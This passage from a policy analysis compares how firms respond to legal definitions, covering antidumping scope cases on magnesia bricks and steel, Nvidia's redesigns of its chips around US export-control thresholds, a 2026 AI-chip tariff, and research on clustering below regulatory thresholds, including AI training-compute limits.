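Steelmakers line their furnaces with heat-resistant bricks. In 2009 Resco, an American manufacturer, petitioned for duties on one type, magnesia carbon bricks, from China and Mexico. Commerce's 2010 orders covered such bricks with at least 70 percent magnesia by weight and anywhere from a trace to 30 percent carbon.

Resco's petition described magnesia alumina carbon bricks as a different product. These contain added alumina (aluminum oxide) and are between 50 and 90 percent magnesia, so some of them also meet the 70 percent minimum. Commerce asked Resco how the proposed wording excluded the other types of brick and invited it to submit a revised version. Resco replied that its petition concerned only magnesia carbon bricks and that it saw no need for changes, but it never specified how much added alumina would make a brick a magnesia alumina carbon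 brick.

Resco had some reason to keep its petition narrow. Only American producers of the product can petition, and those who support the petition must account for at least a quarter of American production and show injury. Judge Reyna (2014), in *Fedmet Resources Corp. v. United States*, saw no evidence that Resco made alumina bricks, so a broader petition might have failed.

In 2011 the importer Fedmet asked Commerce to rule that its Bastion bricks were outside the orders. The bricks contained 8 to 15 percent alumina. At steelmaking temperatures, the alumina helps form spinel, a mineral that closes pores and prevents cracks. Commerce found the history of the orders inconclusive because that history included no chemical definition of the excluded bricks. It then compared Bastion with the covered bricks, found them similar and ruled that the orders covered Bastion.

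The Federal Circuit reversed the ruling two to one in 2014. Judge Reyna held that Commerce should have decided the question on the history alone, because Resco had said repeatedly that it was not seeking duties on alumina bricks. If the two products overlapped, Resco had "surrendered" the overlap by failing to give a cut-off when Commerce asked it to be more specific.

Judge Wallach, who later wrote the Ford decision, dissented. He warned that importers could add a little alumina to ordinary bricks, relabel them and avoid the duties. He also pointed out that Resco itself sold a magnesia carbon brick with 4.6 percent added alumina, and that the USITC had used that brick's price in its investigation. This is hard to reconcile with reading the orders to exclude bricks with any alumina.

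Commerce tried to set the missing threshold. In 2017 it ruled that another importer's bricks were outside the orders if they had at least 5 percent added alumina. In 2019 a group of American producers that included Resco accused Fedmet of evading the duties with a different brand, Pinnacle. Customs at first agreed, but after Fedmet sued, Customs said it could not tell whether the orders covered the bricks and referred the question to Commerce. The Commerce Department (2023) then announced that the duties applied to bricks with less than 5 percent alumina.

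### Eleven samples

The 5 percent threshold was difficult to apply to Fedmet's bricks. Customs had reports on eleven samples, but its laboratories had not all measured alumina the same way.

| Laboratory report | Samples | How the laboratory measured alumina | Commerce's conclusion in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0826 | 2 | X-ray diffraction | Covered, because alumina was below 5 percent |
| 0430 | 4 | Treated everything except magnesia and carbon as alumina | Unclear, because the remainder could include other substances |
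| 1030 and 1071 | 5 | X-ray fluorescence for the amount, diffraction only to detect it | Unclear, because the fluorescence test creates alumina |

Manufacturers sometimes add aluminum metal to bricks as an antioxidant, and the fluorescence test turns that metal into alumina. Commerce decided to count only alumina that was in the brick when it was sold and imported. Although the limit was a clear number, nine of the eleven samples could not be definitively classified until someone settled what to measure and how.

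Customs retested those nine samples with x-ray diffraction. Seven were below 5 percent and two were above it. Counting the two earlier results, nine of the eleven samples were subject to the duty. But all eleven contained some alumina, so if any amount excluded a brick from the orders, Fedmet owed no duty on any of them.

The trade court adopted that reading in December 2024, when Baker held that the 2014 decision had ruled out a cut-off. Commerce changed its ruling under protest. The government then dropped its appeal, but the producers' group, by then only Resco, continued with its own.

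Judge Stoll (2026) affirmed the result for the Federal Circuit in *Fedmet Resources Corporation v. US* on August 11, 2026. The court ruled this way because Resco had declined to define the excluded product when Commerce asked, and Commerce and the USITC had accepted the industry's name for it instead of a chemical formula. Commerce could not add the formula years later. The court did not find that a trace of alumina makes a brick perform differently. Resco argued that a brick should escape the duty only if it contained enough alumina to form spinel. Even if the judges had agreed, the 2014 decision bound them, and only the full court could overturn it.

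The orders covered none of the eleven samples when the exclusion used the bare name, but nine of them when it used a 5 percent cut-off. A functional exclusion for bricks that form spinel might have better matched the reason for distinguishing the products, but someone would have had to heat the bricks or establish how much alumina is enough. An AI law that excluded "scientific models" without defining them could have the same problem as the bare name if a developer added a little chemistry data to its chatbot and claimed the exclusion.

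Resco may still be able to ask Commerce to treat bricks with a trace of alumina as minor alterations. Stoll suggested this, and Baker (2025) had made a similar suggestion the year before in *Fedmet Resources Corporation v. United States*. Fedmet would presumably cite *Wheatland* and argue that the minor alterations rule cannot bring back a product that the petitioner gave up. Resco could answer that the order itself contains no explicit exclusion, as in Deacero's case, and that nobody in 2009 was thinking about bricks with too little alumina to form spinel. Resco's argument seems somewhat stronger, especially since the USITC had looked at the price of a brick with 4.6 percent alumina. The answer will matter only if the orders stay in force long enough, and the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Magnesia Carbon Bricks from China and Mexico* (2026) opened their third five-year review on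 July 1.

### Tariff codes that guide but do not govern

Antidumping orders usually list the tariff codes of the goods they cover, along with a warning that the codes do not define the order's scope. In the pipe case, Commerce stated in its notice that it gave the codes "for convenience and customs purposes" and that the written description was "dispositive". The Court of International Trade's *Wirth Ltd. v. United States* quotes the same wording from a determination on Brazilian steel plate.

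The clause mattered to Novosteel, which imported thick pieces of German steel known as profile slabs. In April 1994 its subsidiary obtained a Customs ruling that placed the slabs under heading 7207, for semi-finished steel. The orders on German steel plate did not list that heading. The slabs entered under it from June 1994 to July 1998, and Customs did not ask for antidumping or countervailing duty deposits, according to the U.S. Court of International Trade.

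Commerce nevertheless ruled against Novosteel, deciding that the written description covered the slabs, and the Federal Circuit upheld the decision in 2002. According to FindLaw's *Novosteel SA v. US* (2002), leaving out a tariff number does not necessarily exclude a product, because a petition need not list every product or code it covers. The evidence against Novosteel included the German manufacturer's brochure, which the Federal Circuit cited when discussing how the manufacturer had processed the steel.

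In the opposite case, Fedmet's Bastion bricks were outside the scope of the orders even though the orders listed their tariff subheading. The list of codes in an order therefore doesn't determine which products are subject to the duty.

Commerce still lists tariff codes because every import declaration has one, so Customs can use the list to pick out shipments that might owe a duty and collect deposits on them. Nobody could check every shipment against the written scope of every order. Because the list had a gap, Novosteel's slabs came in for four years without deposits. Heim and Koessler want to use training compute in roughly the same way, to select the cases that deserve a closer look.

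If the tariff codes were the legal definition, importers would have a strong incentive to get their goods reclassified. In *Nippon Steel*, a few grams of boron per ton moved the steel into a different tariff category. Congress anticipated this in the rule on minor alterations, which applies "whether or not" the altered product keeps the same tariff classification. For the additional duties on Chinese goods, by contrast, the code helps determine liability, as it did for Atlas Power's exclusions.

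The pipe producers wanted tariff codes to have more power than the usual clause gives them. They told Commerce that the tariff number under which pipe entered should decide whether the duty applied, and Commerce wrote a version of that test into the exclusion. This made the order simple to apply at the border, since officials didn't need to find out where each pipe would be used, but it left the producers with no remedy when line pipe was used in ordinary buildings.

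### Fair notice

Importers argue that the government should hold drafters to their wording, because companies rely on it when they invest. Goldberg accepted this argument in Deacero's case. He thought it unfair to impose the duty on a company that had spent substantial sums to make a product it reasonably considered outside the order. American producers could file a new petition if thin rod was harming them.

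A new petition would have required the USITC to decide whether imports of thin rod were causing harm. An inquiry into minor alterations does not require that decision. Commerce must notify the USITC before it extends an order under the other anti-circumvention provisions, but not under this one, apparently because Congress assumed that a minor change could not affect the finding of injury. Goldberg also worried that petitioners could define their product narrowly to make injury easier to prove, then ask Commerce to widen the order once they had it.

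The argument is even stronger for Fedmet because it took no part in the original investigation and had to rely on the public record, where Resco had said more than once that it was not asking for duties on alumina bricks. When Commerce first announced a 5 percent threshold, it was ruling on another company's bricks and said it was not ruling on every product with the same name.

Deacero, though, had notice that a small change might not work. The statute on minor alterations was already 14 years old when Commerce issued the order on wire rod, and a company that takes a quarter of a millimeter off a product can find out that such a law exists. The statute did not specify how small a change was too small, and Congress could not easily have done so. If the law had counted any rod down to 4.5 mm as a minor alteration, manufacturers could have made rod of 4.49 mm.

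Wallach's broader objection in *Fedmet* was that a court rewards whoever finds a gap when it holds Commerce to every omission. He reasoned that Commerce's regulation required it to describe goods in general terms, and that it could not foresee every variation a manufacturer might produce. But Commerce did foresee the variation in that case. It asked Resco about alumina bricks before the investigation began, then accepted an answer that didn't resolve the question.

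Novosteel lost even though its facts were perhaps the most sympathetic. It had an official letter about its tariff code and had imported for four years without paying deposits. But the letter covered classification, not the scope of the orders, and the standard clause is a warning not to treat the two as the same. An importer who wants certainty has to ask Commerce about scope as well as Customs about classification.

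These disputes were slow, whichever side won.

| Drafting choice | Case | Who won | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric range | Deacero | American producers | About 5 years from their request |
| Express exclusion | Wheatland Tube | Foreign pipe producers | About 5 years from the complaint |
| Exclusion by name, without a cut-off | Fedmet's Bastion bricks | Importer | About 3 years from its request |
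| The same exclusion | Fedmet's Pinnacle bricks | Importer | About 7 years from the accusation |
| Codes listed for convenience | Novosteel | American producers | Nearly 8 years from the first imports |

The numeric limit narrowed the argument in Deacero's case, though it did not save time. Nobody had to hire an expert to say what five millimeters meant, and without the anti-circumvention statute Deacero would have won as soon as Commerce compared 4.75 with 5.00. The American producers would then have had to file a new petition. The statute shifted the advantage to them but made the limit less reliable for everyone else.

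Undefined names favored the importer because the courts blamed the petitioner for the ambiguity. That outcome depends on an unusual feature of antidumping law, which is that one of the competing companies proposes the definition and answers questions about it on the record. If the courts had deferred to Commerce, as Wallach wanted, the same vague name would have favored Resco.

Both groups of American producers could probably have avoided their trouble with slightly different wording. The order on wire rod covered only hot-rolled products, and the thinnest rod in the evidence was 4.2 mm, so the petitioners could have proposed a minimum of 4 mm or no minimum. They would have had to defend the wider definition to the USITC, which might have asked about sales of thin rod. Resco could have proposed that the orders cover bricks with up to 5 percent added alumina. It already sold one with 4.6 percent,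 so it could at least have claimed to make the product. Importers would then have had a reason to sell bricks with 5.1 percent, but they would have had to add that much alumina to every brick instead of just a trace.

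## How firms respond to legal lines: AI chip redesigns and trade statistics

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, has repeatedly altered its products for the Chinese market since 2022, whereas Deacero changed its wire rod once, making it a quarter of a millimeter thinner. Nvidia's changes usually came soon after the US government revised the thresholds that determine which chips need an export license.

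The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes these export controls. It publishes a list of goods, most of them described by technical measurements, and companies need a license to send listed goods to certain countries. Until January 2026, BIS normally refused licenses for the most advanced AI chips bound for China, so Nvidia could sell only chips that were not on the list there.

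### The interconnect limit of 2022

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached both of two limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800, which BIS calculated by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a data exchange rate with other chips of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), which matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992, and exchanges data at exactly 600 GB/s.

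About a month later Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computes as fast as the A100 but exchanges data at only 400 GB/s. It then made the H800, a version of its newer H100 with the data rate cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. The H800's processing score was about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but it didn't need a license because a chip had to reach both the processing limit and the data-rate limit to need one.

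In the redesign-cost model, slower links were a small loss for Nvidia compared with losing the Chinese market. Nvidia's customers also lost less than BIS had presumably hoped. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training a leading Chinese model on 2,048 H800s, using software that hid much of the delay from the slower links. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

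### Performance and density

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training, in an explanation quoted by Export Compliance Daily. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data-exchange limit and introduced two measures. *Total processing performance* (TPP) is a more carefully defined version of the old processing score. *Performance density* is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters.

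The new limits, which Mondaq sets out in full, created two categories:

- **Main category:** TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92
- **Lower category:** TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

BIS added density because customers could otherwise buy many small chips and combine them into the equivalent of a restricted one, according to the National Law Review. But a designer can lower a chip's density by making the chip larger. A chip with a TPP of 2,300 and an area of 400 square millimeters has a density of 5.75, which puts it in the lower category. With the same TPP and an area of 800 square millimeters, the density is about 2.9 and the chip needs no license under these limits.

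Nvidia had new chips ready within weeks. The research firm SemiAnalysis published the specifications of three of them, the H20, L20 and L2, in November 2023. The table shows how far each of Nvidia's China chips was below the nearest limit when Nvidia introduced it. The two RTX cards are for video games.

| Chip | Feature that mattered | Value | Limit | Distance below limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
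| A800 and H800 | Data exchange (GB/s) | 400 | 600 | 33% |
| H20 | TPP | 2,368 | 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | Performance density | 3.14 | 3.2 | 1.8% |
| L2 | TPP | 1,544 | 1,600 | 3.5% |
| RTX 4090 D | TPP | 4,708 | 4,800 | 1.9% |
| RTX 5090 D | TPP | 4,750 | 4,800 | 1.0% |

The five chips designed after the 2023 rule are all within 4 percent of a limit, as the redesign-cost model predicts. But the H20's performance cut is much larger than the model predicts, leaving it with 15 percent of the H100's TPP. Nvidia accepted this cut because it lost sales only on the Chinese version, and the alternative was to sell nothing comparable in China.

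Nvidia also improved the features that the rule no longer measured or had never measured. The H20 exchanges data with other chips at 900 GB/s, the same speed as the H100, and reads from its memory at 4,000 GB/s, compared with the H100's 3,350. Memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can generate text, so the H20 was good for running finished models, though poor for training them. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the three months to April 2025.

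The government ended those sales in April 2025 with a letter to Nvidia instead of a new public rule. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the letter required a license for the H20 and for any other chip with the same memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or combination of the two. The Financial Times reported that Intel had told Chinese customers about specific limits, including 1,400 GB/s for memory bandwidth. Nvidia later replaced the RTX 5090 D, which had a memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s, with a 1,344 GB/s version.

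### "Designed or marketed for use in datacenters"

The 2023 limits would have covered many expensive gaming cards. BIS therefore excluded chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Expands Export Controls on Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* describes the exclusion as a way to soften the effect of the broader definition, and Baker McKenzie says high-end gaming chips are likely to benefit.

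For some cards, this functional wording determines the result. The RTX 5090 D has a TPP of 4,750 and a chip area of about 750 square millimeters, which gives it a performance density of about 6.3. It would have been in the main category if Nvidia had designed it for data centers, but as a gaming card with that TPP, it was excluded. The original RTX 4090 was also a gaming card, but its TPP of about 5,285 was too high for the exclusion. A separate license exception let companies export such cards after notifying the government, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). Nvidia made the slower RTX 4090 D for China.

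The wording refers to how the manufacturer designs and markets the product, not to how customers use it. A company that buys 10,000 gaming cards and installs them in a data center has not changed what Nvidia designed them for. The TPP cap limits the harm from this gap by keeping each card fairly slow, but a buyer can partly compensate by using more cards.

Chinese companies now seem to be doing this on a very large scale. In September 2026 Nvidia introduced the RTX Pro 5500, which TweakTown's *NVIDIA debuts RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell workstation GPU with 84GB of GDDR7* (2026) describes as a workstation card with 1.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent then ordered three million of them for AI work, for $35 billion, or about $11,700 each. A later Tom's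 Hardware article, *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, put the orders at twice that value but found that Nvidia could deliver only about 1 percent of them, so these figures mostly show demand rather than chips in use.

It is unclear which limits Nvidia had in mind for this card. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*, reports that it has as many processing cores as the RTX 5090, whose TPP is about 6,700. Either Nvidia has reduced the card's AI performance or it relies on something other than the exclusion for chips with a TPP below 4,800. The card's memory bandwidth is also very close to the limit Intel described, but the figure is rounded to 1.4, so the true value could be on either side of that limit.

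To challenge the "workstation" label, BIS could follow Judge Wallach's approach to Ford's vans and examine the card's brochures, its customers and Nvidia's internal plans. Sales presentations aimed at cloud companies would be evidence that Nvidia marketed the card for data centers. But BIS has mostly responded to workarounds by rewriting its rules, so no court has interpreted the phrase.

These words are harder for a chip factory to apply than for Nvidia, because the factory makes chips to other companies' designs and may never see an advertisement for them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025). Under this rule, the factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is in the main category and meant for data centers unless it has particular kinds of evidence,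 such as an approved company's confirmation that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A number can therefore help rebut the presumption that a chip fits a description, whereas the EU's AI Act uses a number to presume that a model fits one. In November 2026 BIS reduced the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in some countries.

### The rules in late 2026

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Its examples are AMD's MI325X and Nvidia's H200, which has more than six times the TPP of the H20.

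Two of the conditions make redesign less useful. The policy applies to chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, which appears to rule out a new chip designed to fit just below 21,000. An applicant must also explain any change in the product's specifications since launch. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, which provides evidence beyond the exporter's data sheet. Shipments to China cannot exceed half of what the company ships to American customers.

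In November BIS issued a rule aimed at companies that rent chips instead of buying them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The rule defines "significant" as an aggregate TPP above 12,000,000. One H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data center could provide 757 of them without exceeding that threshold.

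A cluster of 757 H200s is small by the standards of frontier training. If each chip averaged 40 percent of about 10^15 operations a second, the cluster would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26.

BIS anticipated that a customer might try to rent 700 chips in each of ten places, so it counts data centers together if their operators network them to work as a unified whole. The customer could still use separate facilities to answer users' questions, but would have trouble training one large model across them. Unlike the customs law that applied to Ford's vans, the rule also covers later changes. If a data center in Norway starts out serving local banks and then rents most of its chips to a Chinese AI company, its operator needs a license at that point.

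The same rule excludes "commercial recommender systems", a functional category covering systems that choose which products or videos a website shows its users. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the exclusion on the grounds that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. However, a company with a legitimate video service could rent chips for recommendations and also use them to train a language model at night, which an inspector could not detect by counting the chips.

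The November rule also requires licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because officials think buyers there are more likely to pass chips on. It exempts American-headquartered companies. Companies headquartered in China already needed a license wherever they operated, as guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had restated in May.

Buyers may already be adjusting to the new rule. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that the vendor GPU Mart attributed a surge in sales of Nvidia's B300 chips to it. This is weak evidence, because a seller has an interest in describing a busy market.

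BIS can respond faster than officials in antidumping cases. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the November rule took effect without prior notice or public comment. BIS took about a year to close the gap that let Nvidia sell the A800, while American steel producers waited about five years for a final decision on Deacero's rod. Even so, Nvidia kept the revenue and its customers kept the chips from all sales made before the change.

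### A tariff with two narrow windows

On January 14, 2026, the day before the relaxed license policy took effect, President Trump signed Proclamation 11002, which imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain AI chips entering the United States. The text, the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), combines tariff codes, numbers and descriptions of use. A product owes the tariff if it passes three tests:

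1. It belongs under subheading 8471.50, 8471.80 or 8473.30, which cover computer processing units, certain other computer units, and computer parts and accessories.
2. It is or contains a logic chip within one of two performance windows. The first is a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s. The second is a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 with bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s.
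3. None of the exemptions for particular uses applies.

The proclamation names no chip, but the windows fit two products. To calculate TPP, an importer takes the highest speed the manufacturer claims and multiplies it by the bit length. Nvidia's data sheet for the standard H200 gives 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second "with sparsity", a technique that skips zeros and doubles the advertised speed. The proclamation does not count that doubling, so the calculation is

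3,958 ÷ 2 × 8 = 15,832.

The H200's memory bandwidth is 4,800 GB/s, so it is inside the first window. AMD gives the MI325X's speed without sparsity as 2,614.9 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

2,614.9 × 8 ≈ 20,919.

The MI325X has a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, which puts it inside the second window. The same calculation puts few other chips inside the windows.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Inside a window? |
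|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 (standard version) | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 NVL | 13,364 | 4,800 | No, TPP too low |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | No, bandwidth too low |
| AMD MI300X | 20,919 | 5,300 | No, bandwidth too low |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | No, both too high |

The tariff's numeric thresholds don't cover the H200 NVL, a slightly slower H200 on a plug-in card. A tariff on "the Nvidia H200" would presumably have covered it, so in this case the thresholds cover less than the product name would. The far more powerful B200 is also untaxed, which would be strange if the aim were to tax the most capable chips.

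The license policy helps explain the choice. It covers exports from the United States after testing in an American laboratory, but factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, so an H200 bound for China has to enter the United States first. Importers can often recover a duty when they re-export goods, a refund called drawback, but the proclamation forbids it. On a $30,000 chip, the government would collect $7,500. Trump had announced in December 2025 that the United States would receive 25 percent of H200 sales to China. The Constitution prohibits taxes on exports, which may be why the government collects the money on import. The proclamation itself gives national security and domestic chip production as its reasons.

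White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* also traces the technical parameters to export control rules. The Commerce Department's underlying report was not yet public when Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* described the tariff, so importers could not consult it for the reasoning behind the windows.

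If the windows are meant to collect money on chips going to China, they leave gaps. The H100, the H200 NVL and the MI300X are all below the limits for case-by-case review, so BIS could license them for China and the tariff would not apply. The proclamation also does not list heading 8542, which covers bare integrated circuits, so an importer could avoid the tariff by bringing in chips before they are mounted on boards, even if their TPP and bandwidth fell within the windows.

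AMD could also move the MI325X out of its window by cutting the chip's speed by 0.6 percent, which would lower its TPP to about 20,793, below the minimum of 20,800. The redesign-cost model strongly favors this change, since AMD would give up less than 1 percent of performance to avoid a 25 percent tax. But to sell the altered chip in China, AMD would still need a license and would have to explain the new specification to the officials who decide whether to grant it. Firms that depend on an agency's discretion therefore have a reason not to exploit such gaps.

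### Proving where a chip will go

Most American buyers are supposed to avoid the tariff through its exemptions, which cover chips for use in:

- large US data centers
- repairs and replacements
- research and development
- startups
- consumer devices outside data centers
- civilian industry outside data centers
- the public sector

The Commerce Secretary can add other uses that strengthen the American technology supply chain.

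Some of these descriptions contain numeric thresholds. A "U.S. data center" must have more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI work. A "startup" is an "emerging growth company" under securities law, which broadly means a company with annual revenue below about $1.2 billion. Suppose a cloud company with $2 billion in revenue imports H200s for a new 60-megawatt facility. It meets neither definition and could owe 25 percent, while a competitor importing them for a 110-megawatt facility would owe nothing.

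The cloud company might still claim the research exemption. The proclamation defines research and development to include any systematic application of knowledge to produce useful "materials, devices, services or methods", which could describe much of ordinary AI business. The numeric exemptions would then matter mainly to companies reluctant to rely on the research exemption.

An importer claims an exemption by declaring its tariff heading, such as 9903.79.03 for data centers. Willson International's *Section 232 Import Duties* told the company's customers to check Customs' guidance and mark their documents accordingly. The proclamation lets the Commerce Secretary decide whether importers must also file end-use certifications. End use is difficult to prove because it happens after import and can change. For example, a server installed in an exempt data center in March can be shipped abroad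 in September. Elsewhere in the tariff schedule, when the duty depends on actual use, importers must generally prove that use within three years of entry.

The Commerce Secretary was due to report on the market for data center chips by July 1, 2026, so that Trump could decide whether to modify the tariff. It is unclear whether Trump has since changed the windows, and no court appears to have interpreted them.

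### Evasion across thousands of products

The chip rules involve a handful of companies, but economists have used trade statistics to study much larger groups of firms. They compare what one country records as exports with what its trading partner records as imports. The two figures should roughly match. If the gap is larger for heavily taxed goods, importers are probably lying to customs officials.

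Fisman and Wei (2004), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, applied this method to shipments from Hong Kong to mainland China in the late 1990s. For each product, they calculated the gap between Hong Kong's reported exports and China's reported imports, then compared it with China's tariff and value-added tax. The gap was about 3 percent larger for each additional percentage point of tax, so a ten-point difference would correspond to a gap about a third larger.

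Fisman and Wei also looked for relabelling. Suppose one type of electric motor carries a 30 percent tax and a similar type 10 percent. If importers declare the first as the second, China's records will show too few of the higher-taxed type and too many of the lower-taxed type. Consistent with this pattern, they found that for a given tax on a product, the gap was larger when closely related products had lower taxes. They concluded that importers were misclassifying goods as well as understating their value.

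Shipping costs, delays and honest differences in coding also produce gaps between two countries' records, but these would distort the result only if they were larger for highly taxed goods. The finding comes from one border in a period when Chinese customs enforcement was weak, and it is harder to know how far it applies elsewhere.

Javorcik and Narciso (2008), in *Differentiated Products and Evasion of Import Tariffs*, used data on German exports to ten Eastern European countries from 1992 to 2003 to test whether evasion is greater when officials have trouble comparing goods. Standard goods, such as copper or wheat, have a market price that officials can look up, while differentiated goods, such as machines or clothing, vary in quality and brand. A one-percentage-point increase in the tariff was associated with an increase in the gap between reported exports and reported imports of about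 0.4 percent for standard goods and 1.7 percent for differentiated goods.

AI models are more like machines than copper, so a regulator should expect developers' claims about capability to be harder to check than a simple count. But the extra evasion in Eastern Europe came mainly from false prices, not from disputes about what a product was. Both studies also measure dishonesty, whereas Nvidia's redesigns were public and, as far as anyone has shown, lawful. Better inspection reduces false declarations, but it doesn't affect redesigned chips such as the H20, whose stated TPP of 2,368 is accurate.

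### Clustering at a threshold

Japan's fuel-economy rules allow a closer comparison with chip redesign, because manufacturers changed real products. The rules set easier targets for heavier weight classes. Under one set of standards, a car weighing 1,260 kilograms had to travel 16 kilometers on a liter of fuel, but one weighing 1,270 kilograms had to travel only 13. A manufacturer could therefore qualify for the easier target by adding ten kilograms to the lighter car.

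Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, estimated that manufacturers had made about 10 percent of cars on the Japanese market heavier because of the rules, by an average of 110 kilograms. They drew a smooth curve through the car weights away from the class boundaries to estimate how many cars would have had each weight without the weight classes, then counted the excess just inside each heavier class.

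That average is much larger than a last-minute adjustment would be. Manufacturers added weight to cars that had been well away from the boundary, much as Nvidia redesigned its chip to make the H20, though the carmakers' reward was smaller. The added weight also worked against the purpose of the rules, since heavier cars burn more fuel.

Firms also respond to thresholds based on their own size. In France, many labor laws apply once a firm has 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found an unusual number of firms just below that line in records from 1995 to 2007, and estimated that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labor. California's $500 million revenue threshold could prompt the same behavior, but only from AI companies with revenue near it.

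None of this research compares numeric thresholds with functional descriptions. Economists can count firms on either side of 50 employees, or products on either side of 1,265 kilograms, but a phrase like "designed for datacenters" has no scale along which products could cluster. Manufacturers might respond to such wording as often as they respond to a number, by changing their advertising, but statisticians would have trouble detecting it.

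### Do AI developers stop short of the line?

There appears to be no documented case of an AI developer reducing a training run to stay below a legal threshold. Two models came close to the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations without reaching it: Qwen-2.5 72B, at 7.9 × 10^24, and Inflection-2.5, at 8.4 × 10^24 by its developer's account. Both came out in 2024, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied, and nothing suggests that the law influenced their size.

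The absence of cases is weak evidence that AI developers aren't deliberately staying below compute thresholds. Nvidia has to publish its chips' speeds to sell them, so anyone can calculate a chip's TPP, but many AI developers keep their training compute secret. A developer that deliberately stopped at 9.8 × 10^24 operations would look the same from outside as one that had run out of money or data.

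Even good public figures might not reveal a small amount of trimming. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models between 10^25 and about 4.6 × 10^26 operations. If they were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, there would be about 20 in each tenfold range, and at that density roughly one model would fall between 9 × 10^24 and 10^25 by chance. Researchers would need to find about four there before coincidence became an unlikely explanation. They would also need accurate figures, because the 2.2-fold error in Epoch's benchmark-based estimates would make a tight cluster at 9.9 × 10^24 appear spread from about 4.5 × 10^24 to 2.2 × 10^25.

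Developers have also had little reason to trim their training compute so far, because most of these laws are new or not yet in force. The state laws mostly require documents and incident reports, which cost far less than a frontier training run, whereas Nvidia stood to lose a market worth billions of dollars. The leading AI companies are well past 10^25 operations, so any trimming to stay under that threshold would probably come from smaller companies that outsiders watch less closely.

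A lack of clustering would not prove that thresholds don't affect developers' behavior, either, because a company that avoided the law through distillation or longer answers might have total training compute far from the threshold.

The European Commission is in the best position to check how close developers come to the legal thresholds for training computation. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to record the computation they used for training, even if it was below 10^25 floating-point operations, and the Commission can now demand those records. Regulators in California, New York and Illinois have less information, because a developer that stays below 10^26 operations has no duty to tell them how close it came.

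## Definitions that combine a number with a description, and how far customs experience applies to AI

If the Commission's records showed that a developer had stopped training a model at 9.8 × 10^24 operations, the Commission could still designate the model based on its capabilities. California has no such power over a model just below 10^26 operations. Lawmakers can combine numbers and descriptions in several ways, which differ in the mistakes they correct and in who bears the burden of correcting them.

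### A number that the developer can rebut

Under the EU's *rebuttable presumption*, models trained with more than 10^25 operations fall into a stricter class by default. This gives companies early notice that the stricter rules may apply, and they can argue that a harmless or outdated model should be excluded.

A developer's chances of avoiding coverage depend heavily on what it has to disprove. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that Article 51 requires systemic risk as well as high-impact capabilities. Commission guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025) describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models and able to have a significant impact on the EU market. If Article 51 requires both, a developer could admit that its model is among the best and still argue that it poses no systemic risk because only three hospitals use it. The Commission might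 answer that someone who stole a copy of the model could use it anywhere.

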